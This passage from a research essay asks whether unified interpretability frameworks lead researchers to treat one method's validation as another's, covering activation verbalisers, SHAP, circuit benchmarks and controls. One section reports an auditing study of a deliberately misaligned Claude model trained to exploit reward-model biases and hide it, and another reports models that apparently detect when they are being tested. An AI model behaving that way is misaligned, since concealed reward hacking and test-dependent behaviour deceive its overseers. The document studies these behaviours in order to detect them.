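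Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), knowing that the activation is horizontal settles the matter, so the description earns a reward. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those from ordinary training, and fewer of their claims lacked support in the text:

| Model | Ordinary training | Flow-NLA |
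|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

However, most claims are still unsupported, and a false claim can earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor find the right activation. Denamganaï suggests training the models to rank true descriptions above false ones that differ in a detail. That addresses the objection more directly, but it needs examples whose truth people can check, which are easy to find for claims about the input text but hard for claims about a model's intentions.

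Šekrst and Geld propose keeping the autoencoder and testing its descriptions by intervention. Researchers would change one clause of a description, convert both versions into activations and add the difference to the model's own activation. If the reconstruction does not change, the score never supported the clause. If it does, researchers can check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

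Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done this in two case studies. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is some evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", but as with Bhalla and colleagues' edits about coffee, the added direction might promote "mouse" even if the model had no such plan.

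The other case study is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, although the edit did not add the word "odd" or any number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but deny that this makes the activation a belief about rewards, since it could also represent the instruction or a tendency towards a certain output. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

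### How much the auditing successes prove

The autoencoders have helped researchers find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirm the lead without relying on the reconstruction score. But the case studies can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they don't include a count of the leads that were not confirmed.

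It is harder to confirm independently whether a model knows it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness moved it in the expected direction.

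Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Their objection to the word "awareness" is sound. But the weaker conclusion may be enough for someone who only wants to know which tests a model detects as artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend the measure only for comparisons.

The most ambitious test was an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find this root cause without access to the training data. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than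 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended the scoring rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which may have favoured the autoencoder somewhat.

Li and colleagues' question about where an answer comes from applies here too. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had itself learned about the invented study. When it mentioned reward-model biases, it may have drawn on its own weights rather than the activation. This possibility hardly matters to an auditor, because the copy's knowledge reveals what the original has learned, but it weakens the evidence that the verbaliser reads activations.

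There is some evidence that the activations contributed. Explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models, and earlier work with other methods had also failed to find the general concept at later layers. If the explanations came only from the verbaliser's own knowledge, the layer should have mattered less. A more direct control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 and count how often its explanations still mention the biases.

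## Whether a shared framework leads researchers to treat validation as shared

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both fit the Patchscopes notation, but a successful test of one is weak evidence for the other. Six other families of methods and tests contain similar gaps:

| Case | Framework | What differed | Source of disagreement | Did the framework reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
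| feature attribution | Shapley values; local function approximation | treatment of absent features; disturbance of the input | different target quantities | Shapley values: no; local function approximation: mostly |
| tests of an explanation | causal abstraction | which values the test compares; which swaps it makes | different target quantities; weak tests | mostly |
| alignment search | causal abstraction | which alignment maps the search may use | weak test | yes in the theory, no in the reported score |
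| activation patching | causal abstraction | direction, prompts and metric; exact effect or gradient estimate | target quantities, settings and estimation noise | mostly not |
| circuit scores | causal abstraction | replacement values; way of averaging | target quantities, settings and estimation noise | no |
| lenses and Patchscopes | Patchscopes; encoder–decoder framework | training objective; computation after the patch | different target quantities | partly |
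| activation verbalisers | Patchscopes | training objective; way of scoring the text | different target quantities; weak tests | no |

A "no" means that someone who knew only the framework's description of the methods could not have seen why the methods would disagree. Frameworks usually expose a difference only when their formulas have a symbol for it. Local function approximation has one for the disturbance of the input, but differences in the values that an ablation inserts or the objective used to train a verbaliser are missed because they have no symbol. Some of the entries are judgement calls. For example, causal abstraction gets credit for the tests of an explanation because Jenner and colleagues used it to find the conflicts, although Geiger and colleagues' version of causal scrubbing hides one of them.

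### What researchers' papers show

A framework can obscure a difference between methods without misleading anyone. No study appears to have measured whether researchers trust a method more because a related method has passed a test. Researchers could study this fairly easily by describing two methods to a group of their peers, telling half of them that both are special cases of one formula, and asking everyone how much a successful test of one method raises their confidence in the other. For now, the evidence comes from what people write in their papers.

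Researchers count agreement between related methods as confirmation. In their study of written reasoning, Li and colleagues "validate the logit lens through concordance with Patchscopes" and the tuned lens. All three methods and the study's additional ablation rely on the unembedding matrix, so a problem with how that matrix represents an answer could affect all the checks.

Medical research has similar examples. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends adding LIME and other methods to SHAP to "confirm robustness". But Kernel SHAP is LIME with different weights, and both usually ignore correlations when they switch features off, so both may query the model about patients who could not exist. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* compares a SHAP ranking with permutation importance, which measures how much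 worse a model does after someone shuffles one feature, because correlated features make SHAP values unstable. But shuffling one of two correlated features also creates unrealistic patients, so this check has part of the same problem.

Even papers that warn against relying on one method can treat validation as shared. Elangovan and Ting credit DenseNet201 with "cross-method robustness" because its explanations were about equally stable under LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. But the two methods are closely related, and the similar scores show only that the highlighted regions changed by about as much under each method, not that both methods highlighted the same regions.

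In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) use the term "agreement as evaluation" for judging an explanation method by how well it correlates with others. They trace the practice to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who argued that attention weights are poor explanations partly because they correlate weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism and presented higher correlations as evidence that attention had become more faithful.

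To see what such correlations mean, Neely and colleagues compared five attribution methods on two kinds of network and five language datasets. They used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{word pairs in the same order} - \text{word pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all word pairs}}$$

The study's averages exclude comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version, because algorithmic similarity biases the agreement. But even similar methods can disagree: Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their average tau was 0.28, which means they put about 64% of word pairs in the same order. On one set of film reviews, their tau was 0.81 for an LSTM (an older kind of language network) and 0.04 for a small transformer. Their agreement on the LSTM was therefore no grounds for treating them as interchangeable on the transformer.

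Low agreement is not necessarily a fault either. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) objects that evaluating methods by their agreement assumes there is one ideal explanation. It also argues that similar explanations do not always have correlated rankings. For example, two methods might both give one word nearly all the credit but order the remaining words differently.

None of these examples shows that a framework prompted the inference. Clear cases of a paper citing a related method's validation in place of its own are also hard to find. The nearest evidence is an audit in Lin and Liu's *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. Two people coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details. By their count, 19 to 26 of the papers used a metric such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needs. The range reflects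 two ways of settling disagreements between the coders. Their agreement on this question was modest, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on its assumptions, but they based this on abstracts, which would not show whether a paper had one. Their separate audit of ten papers is better evidence because they searched the main text. They found no such section, although six papers partly discussed their assumptions.

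By the stricter count, all three papers on causal abstraction made this substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. The causal abstraction framework covers both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on patching illusions made researchers who study activation patching more careful. The sample is too small to conclude much, though. Assigning the five positive results to the ten papers at random would give one to each of the three causal abstraction papers about one time in twelve.

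Some researchers cite a framework and remain careful. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what language models do when a comment contradicts the code beneath it. They cite causal abstraction, but they also repeat warnings about patching from Zhang and Nanda and from Heimersheim and Nanda, and they patch in both directions. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* calls SHAP by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical and oncology literature, but warns readers not to mistake its popularity for causal validity. The founders of frameworks may not encourage researchers to treat validation as shared, either. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a language for "explicating and comparing methodologies", which does not imply that the methods share evidence.

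### Convenience, defaults and familiar tasks

Researchers may also skip validation for reasons unrelated to frameworks. The best evidence is for convenience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for another 2026 paper titled *Position*, about the foundations of explainability. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Of the 34, 18 named ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and only 10 rigorous research. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

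Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three major machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If these figures are roughly right, researchers more often do too little formal work than put too much faith in it.

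The effect of SHAP's convenience is difficult to separate from the effect of its unifying framework. One software package offers several methods under the SHAP name, and the uniqueness theorem probably helped make that name popular. The survey cannot rule out that respondents who chose SHAP because everyone uses it were influenced by the framework without having read about it.

Two studies could also agree because they ran the same default settings. Nine of the 34 respondents had trouble with unclear parameter choices, and people who don't know which baseline to use will probably keep the one in the package. Such agreement is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens.

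Relying on familiar tasks carries a similar risk. Researchers trust many circuit methods because the methods recover the published circuit for indirect object identification. If that circuit omits a component, a method scores better by omitting it too. Researchers could mistakenly trust that score even if they didn't know about causal abstraction.

The underlying worry is much older than these frameworks. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that researchers measure several traits by several methods, because two tests can agree merely because they use the same method. Conflicting results also arise without a framework, and a framework can sometimes resolve them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer, et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third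 study placed both under a unifying framework and found that each was partly correct, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

On this evidence, frameworks may encourage people to treat validation as shared, but convenience explains much of the same behaviour and has more support.

### When agreement counts as confirmation

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) explains when agreement between methods should persuade us. He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several ways of measuring or deriving it that are at least partly independent. He adds that researchers should find out where the methods stop agreeing and explain why. If they wrongly assume that their methods are independent, they get what he calls illusory robustness.

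A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a claim about a network has a 50% chance of being true, and a method supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one positive result, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

Now suppose a second method with the same error rates also gives a positive result. How much this adds depends on how often the second method simply repeats the first one's verdict, right or wrong:

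| How often the second method repeats the first | Both positive if the claim is true | Both positive if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94% |
| half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 86% |
| always | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |

If the methods always err together, the second result adds nothing. Even if the second method repeats the first method's result only half the time, more than half of the benefit of adding it is lost.

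Related methods are not usually in the bottom row, because methods that always erred together would never disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP often disagree, so their agreement on a particular input is some evidence that the result is correct. But the calculation assumes that both methods test the same claim. If they estimate different quantities, their agreement may not confirm either result. For example, the interventional and conditional Shapley values can be equal for one model even though neither validates the other.

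Choosing methods from different families does not guarantee independence. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. They argue that the first kind of independence is not enough for a robustness argument. For example, Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form. A probe and an ablation are very different methods, but on such data the results of both would fit the claim that the neuron detects doctors, even if it really detects men. To separate the two claims, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs, rather than a third method.

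*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study of the first image of the black hole M87*, describes the same kind of failure. Tests sometimes agree because they share assumptions, and then their agreement adds little evidence. Interpretability researchers therefore need to know which assumptions two methods share. A shared framework can help, since it sets out some of those assumptions side by side.

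Researchers can also try to measure how much judges or methods overlap. *EviDial* (2026), a study of whether AI predictions of depression rest on evidence in the conversation, had five language-model judges label 5,283 items. They were unanimous on 73.1% of them. The study then calculated the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between judges. Five uncorrelated judges would give a ratio of 5, and five identical ones a ratio of 1. The actual ratio was 1.40, about what one would get if every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.8. *EviDial* concludes that the five judges contribute roughly as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

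That conclusion is a little too strong, because judges also correlate when they are all right. Five perfect judges would have a ratio of 1 even if they had worked independently. Testing whether methods share errors requires cases where the right answer is known from another source. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish whether sparse autoencoders, probes and alignment searches find equivalent features from whether any of them finds the true ones. The first question is probably easier to answer.

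### Unification and pluralism

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much science should value unification. Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that explaining something means fitting it into a small set of argument patterns that account for many different facts, which makes unification part of understanding the world. Newton's laws are a standard example, because the same kind of calculation covers falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets.

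Pluralists doubt that science needs, or will ever have, a single scheme of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* describes Patrick Suppes's 1977 address "The Plurality of Science" as an important point in this movement, which also includes Nancy Cartwright. A pluralist about methods would keep several that answer different questions and connect them when a particular problem requires it. For example, restoring a component tests sufficiency and corrupting it tests necessity, and neither result makes the other redundant.

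The dispute matters less for shared validation than it might seem. Kitcher's patterns unify facts about the world, and each new fact that fits a pattern is some evidence for it. The interpretability frameworks mostly unify methods. A formula that covers LIME and Kernel SHAP describes how they are related, but it doesn't explain anything about a bank's model, and fitting the formula doesn't make either method more accurate. Someone can therefore fully accept Kitcher's view and still ask for separate evidence for each method.

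The two views lead to different advice when explanations compete. A unificationist would look for an account that covers both, as the third study in Lan and colleagues' example did, or prefer the simpler one. But preferring the simpler explanation can still leave several candidates, as it did for the small XOR network. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a symmetry of the model exchanges the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Pluralism, however, can make it difficult to say that any method has failed if each is allowed to address a different question.

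Wimsatt also argues that rebuilding a richly connected theory on a few axioms makes it less reliable, because the derivations get longer and the alternative routes disappear. If each step of a derivation has a probability $p$ of being wrong and the errors are independent, a derivation with $m$ steps fails with probability $1 - (1-p)^m$. With ten steps and a 1% error rate, that is 9.6%. But if a result has $m$ independent derivations that each fail with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^m$. Three derivations that each fail 10% of the time all fail only 0.1% of the time. An error in one axiom also damages more of the rebuilt theory.

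Interpretability frameworks do not have to reduce the number of methods researchers use or test. Writing ten methods as settings of one formula leaves all ten available. The number would fall if researchers took the formula as a reason to run only one method, or to test only one and trust the rest.

### Settings that people can state or omit

The best defence of frameworks is that an open setting invites people to state their choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how this can work. They write eight measures of faithfulness in one form:

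$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is an explanation, and each $\omega$ is a comparison between the input and an altered version of it. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons to make, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging.

Two of the measures are sufficiency, which is how far the model's score falls when one keeps only the words an explanation selects, and comprehensiveness, which is how far it falls when one deletes them. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a model gives "great, never boring" a score of 0.9 for being positive, and two explanations each select one word:

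| Selected word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "never" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency favours "great" and comprehensiveness favours "never". They conflict because they differ in what Shanklin and colleagues call $\nu$ and $\ell$. Sufficiency keeps the word and treats a high score as better, while comprehensiveness deletes it and treats a low score as better. To choose between them, a researcher has to decide whether the explanation is meant to show that the word is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on it.

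Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures share one requirement, accuracy about the model, but that this requirement does not specify what an explanation claims, so the intended use has to justify that choice. They use the example of the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants with the principal reasons for the decision. Under official guidance, lenders can find those reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people at or just above the passing score or the average for all applicants.

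This narrows the choice but does not settle it. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who gets 6 points for income and 4 for savings. People who just passed average 9 and 5, so the applicant is 3 points below them on income and 1 on savings, which makes income the main reason. The average for all applicants is 7 and 7, and measured against that, the main reason is savings. The lender can defend either answer, but only if it has recorded which comparison it used.

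Other frameworks make explicit different choices. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) assigns a symbol to the population of intervention tests that a study averages its metric over. This would have helped with Network B, where the false explanation scored 0.1 on all pairs of inputs but 1 on a badly chosen subset.

The main objection is that choices such as the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution are "often left implicit", as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes. Even when a framework has a symbol for a choice, a paper using that framework may not report the value. The framework may even make the omission less noticeable, because its name sounds like a full description of the method.

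Lin and Liu would therefore require papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed. They admit that these disclosures could become boilerplate. Lan and colleagues similarly warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they also propose a system for tracing each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. That would address borrowed validation more directly, because readers could see whether the evidence for a method came from tests of that method or of a related one.

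## Testing different methods against known answers

Evidence for one method would also support another if the two had a record of succeeding and failing on the same cases. To build that record, researchers need to test many methods on models whose mechanisms they already know. They don't have this knowledge for ordinary trained models, so several groups have built models with known mechanisms.

### Planting a circuit

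In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to use circuits they had chosen in advance. Of these circuits, 85 came from short programs, and the other was a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Existing software can compile such programs directly into transformers, but most weights in a compiled model are zero, so it is a poor substitute for a trained one.

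Gupta and colleagues built on the earlier method of rewarding a network when its outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Under that method, components that researchers have not assigned to any step of the algorithm can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x + 2$, and the network has three components that hold $3x + 2$, $x$ and $x$, of which only the first is assigned. The network outputs the first plus the second minus the third. When $x$ is 1, the output is 5. Swapping in the first component from a run where $x$ is 4 gives 14, which matches the algorithm. But swapping in only the second gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$, although an unassigned component should not affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned components during training and penalised any change in the output.

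They then ran five circuit search methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, so chance is 0.5. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based mostly on published circuits, had found those two methods about equally good.

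Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these simple models won't give faithful results on large ones, but a gradient method could fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. Plain edge attribution patching, a gradient method, did poorly, and the researchers found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. A method that succeeds on these models may still fail on a language model, because each planted model runs a single algorithm, while a language model runs many that may share components.

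Even the known answer depends on how components are ablated. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only the components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some components outside it mattered too. Training penalised only the effects of swapping activations between inputs, so a component outside the circuit could still supply a constant that the network needs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

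The same difficulty arises for feature attribution. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the true importance of part of an input as the change in the model's output when that part is removed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and an input has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so each has a true importance of 0. A method that computes Shapley values would give each feature 0.5 and be counted as wrong, even though it correctly computes the quantity it is meant to.

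### Two tracks and two kinds of faithfulness

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four ordinary language models and one planted circuit. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. The main tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Every input has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations, so the interventions are the same for every method.

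In the circuit track, each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the components that help a model do a task, and to find every component that affects the result, including those that work against the right answer. They therefore split it into two metrics, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

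$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness, scaled so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Suppose one method's circuits score 1.2 at almost every size, because they leave out heads that oppose the right answer, and another's score 0.9. The first method has the better CPR, 1.2 against 0.9, but the second has the better CMD, 0.1 against 0.2, because its circuits behave more like the model. With a single faithfulness score, two researchers could disagree about which method is better without noticing that one wanted circuits that perform well and the other wanted circuits that match the model.

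These are some of the results for indirect object identification. The planted circuit uses the ranking score from InterpBench, where higher is better, and the other columns give the CMD, where lower is better:

| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
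| EAP-IG (averaged over inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (averaged over activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small, far behind on Qwen, and worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was hurt by being run on fewer examples, and that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Whatever the reason, a good result on one model was not good evidence that even the same method would work well on another. Attribution patching, which approximates exact patching, did much better than it in two of the three cases. EAP-IG had the best results overall.

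The ranking also favours methods that resemble the test. Mueller and colleagues scored all circuits by inserting activations from the partner inputs. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used those activations to find the circuit, but 0.29 when it used mean activations.

In the variable track, distributed alignment search generally did best. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about which continent a city is on, the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) across layers was 75% for alignment search, 68% for individual neurons, 64% for sparse autoencoder features and 53% for the whole activation. But alignment search trains its features to maximise IIA, so its lead mainly shows that this training works. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a reference point for methods that learn features without knowing the algorithm. The comparison between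 neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because the same procedure selected from both. In most of these tests, autoencoder features were no better than neurons, although they are meant to be an improvement.

### Predicting decisions a model does not explain

A benchmark can avoid some disputes about the right circuit by testing whether a method helps predict what a model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten fields, such as price or colour. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to cite irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

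For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions, along with the output of one interpretability method, and wrote down a likely rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. The baseline used the ten examples alone. Average accuracy, with 90% confidence intervals, was:

| Information added to the examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
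|---|---|---|---|
| relevance patching | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| sparse autoencoder with gradient | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
| the model's own explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |

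Relevance patching, which modifies how gradients pass back through the network, did best among the interpretability methods. Its interval lies above the baseline's in the first two columns and overlaps it slightly in the third. The plain gradient's interval overlaps the baseline's in every column. But all the methods were tested on the same models and examples, so comparing them model by model could reveal differences too small to see from these intervals.

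The gains are modest. A simple program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without any access to the model's internals, though it relied on the rule being a tree, which an auditor would not normally know. The gradient methods looked better on the narrower question of whether the written rule named the right fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4 ± 2.7 out of 100 on this question, compared with 61.6 ± 3.9 for the examples alone. It helped identify the relevant fields, but GPT-5.1 still had to work out the thresholds from ten examples.

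Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other methods added so little. For the logit lens, the identity of a field explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens may have decoded the activations correctly and still not helped, because a field can be present in an activation without the decision depending on it. Although gradients helped on their own, using them to select sparse autoencoder features did not.

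The rules and fields in Pando are much simpler than anything an auditor would face, and a different language model might make better use of the same information. But the baseline makes the positive results easy to interpret. Without it, the logit lens's 75% accuracy would have looked like a success.

### Controls that any method can face

Planted models are expensive, and researchers also need checks for models whose mechanisms they don't know. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers omit even simple baselines. Four kinds of control work for almost any method:

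- **An untrained model.** Researchers give the same network random weights and repeat the analysis. A score that stays high cannot be evidence of something the model learned, as when alignment searches succeeded on untrained Pythia models.
- **Shuffled labels.** Researchers train the method to find a property they have made up. For a probe of word classes, they might give every word in the vocabulary a random class and keep it the same in all sentences, so that the probe can memorise it.
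- **Held-out inputs.** The new inputs should differ in ways that matter. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains probes for truth on one subject, such as the locations of cities, and tests them on others, such as medical indications.
- **Simple baselines.** These include random components, individual neurons and the input text alone. A circuit of 50 edges should be compared with random circuits of 50 edges.

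Suppose a small probe is right 90% of the time on real word classes and 55% on shuffled ones, while a large probe scores 95% and 90%. The large probe is more accurate, but it does only 5 points better on real classes than on shuffled ones, compared with 35 for the small probe. Most of the large probe's accuracy could come from memorising words, so its result is weaker evidence that the activations distinguish word classes.

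Researchers can use these procedures to test every method, but the results for one method don't carry over to another. Even if a linear probe fails on shuffled labels, as it should, a non-linear probe may succeed on them. Passing all four controls also doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

### Separating the method from the concept

Comparing methods can be informative even when researchers have no known answer to check them against. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) measure each of several traits with each of several methods and arrange the correlations in a matrix. This helps researchers tell whether two tests agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method.

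Suppose researchers want to know how strongly each of 200 activations represents anger and urgency. They get scores for both concepts from a linear probe and from an activation oracle, and repeat each measurement to see how consistent it is. These invented results show the problem:

| | Probe: anger | Probe: urgency | Oracle: anger | Oracle: urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe: anger** | (0.90) | | | |
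| **Probe: urgency** | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| **Oracle: anger** | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| **Oracle: urgency** | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The values in brackets are correlations between repeated measurements, and they show that both methods are consistent. The two methods also agree somewhat about each concept. Their scores for the same concept have a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for different concepts measured by different methods. But the probe's scores for anger correlate more with its scores for urgency (0.60) than with the oracle's scores for anger. Someone who had only the probe might conclude that the network represents anger and urgency in nearly the same way.

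The matrix gives a rough estimate of how much the method contributes to the scores. Scores for different concepts correlate at 0.60 when they come from the same method and at 0.10 when they come from different methods, so sharing a method adds about 0.50. If a score is the sum of independent contributions from the concept, the method and noise, then half of its variation comes from the method and 35% from the concept. For example, the probe might respond to long texts and the oracle to dramatic wording.

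Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in much of the psychology of their time. In one data set from 1934, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the children's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

AI researchers have since used the design. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies it to measures of explanation quality, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts. It would also suit interpretability methods that are meant to measure the same quantity. A low correlation between a probe and a patching effect would not count against either, because they are meant to measure different quantities. High correlations can come from a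 shared bias, so Campbell and Fiske recommend choosing methods that have no obvious reason to share one.

### One scheme for evaluating every method

Two proposals from 2026 would put all interpretability methods through a common evaluation. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report five properties: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They also want researchers to report failures and comparisons with simple baselines and random components of matched size. Reporting all of this would prevent many of the problems described in earlier sections.

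As with completeness, though, the scheme measures stability differently for different methods. For sparse autoencoders, it means that training with another random seed produces similar features, while for steering vectors it includes whether the effect persists at different strengths. Even a single formula can leave the result open. The necessity of a set of components $S$ is

$$\mathrm{necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

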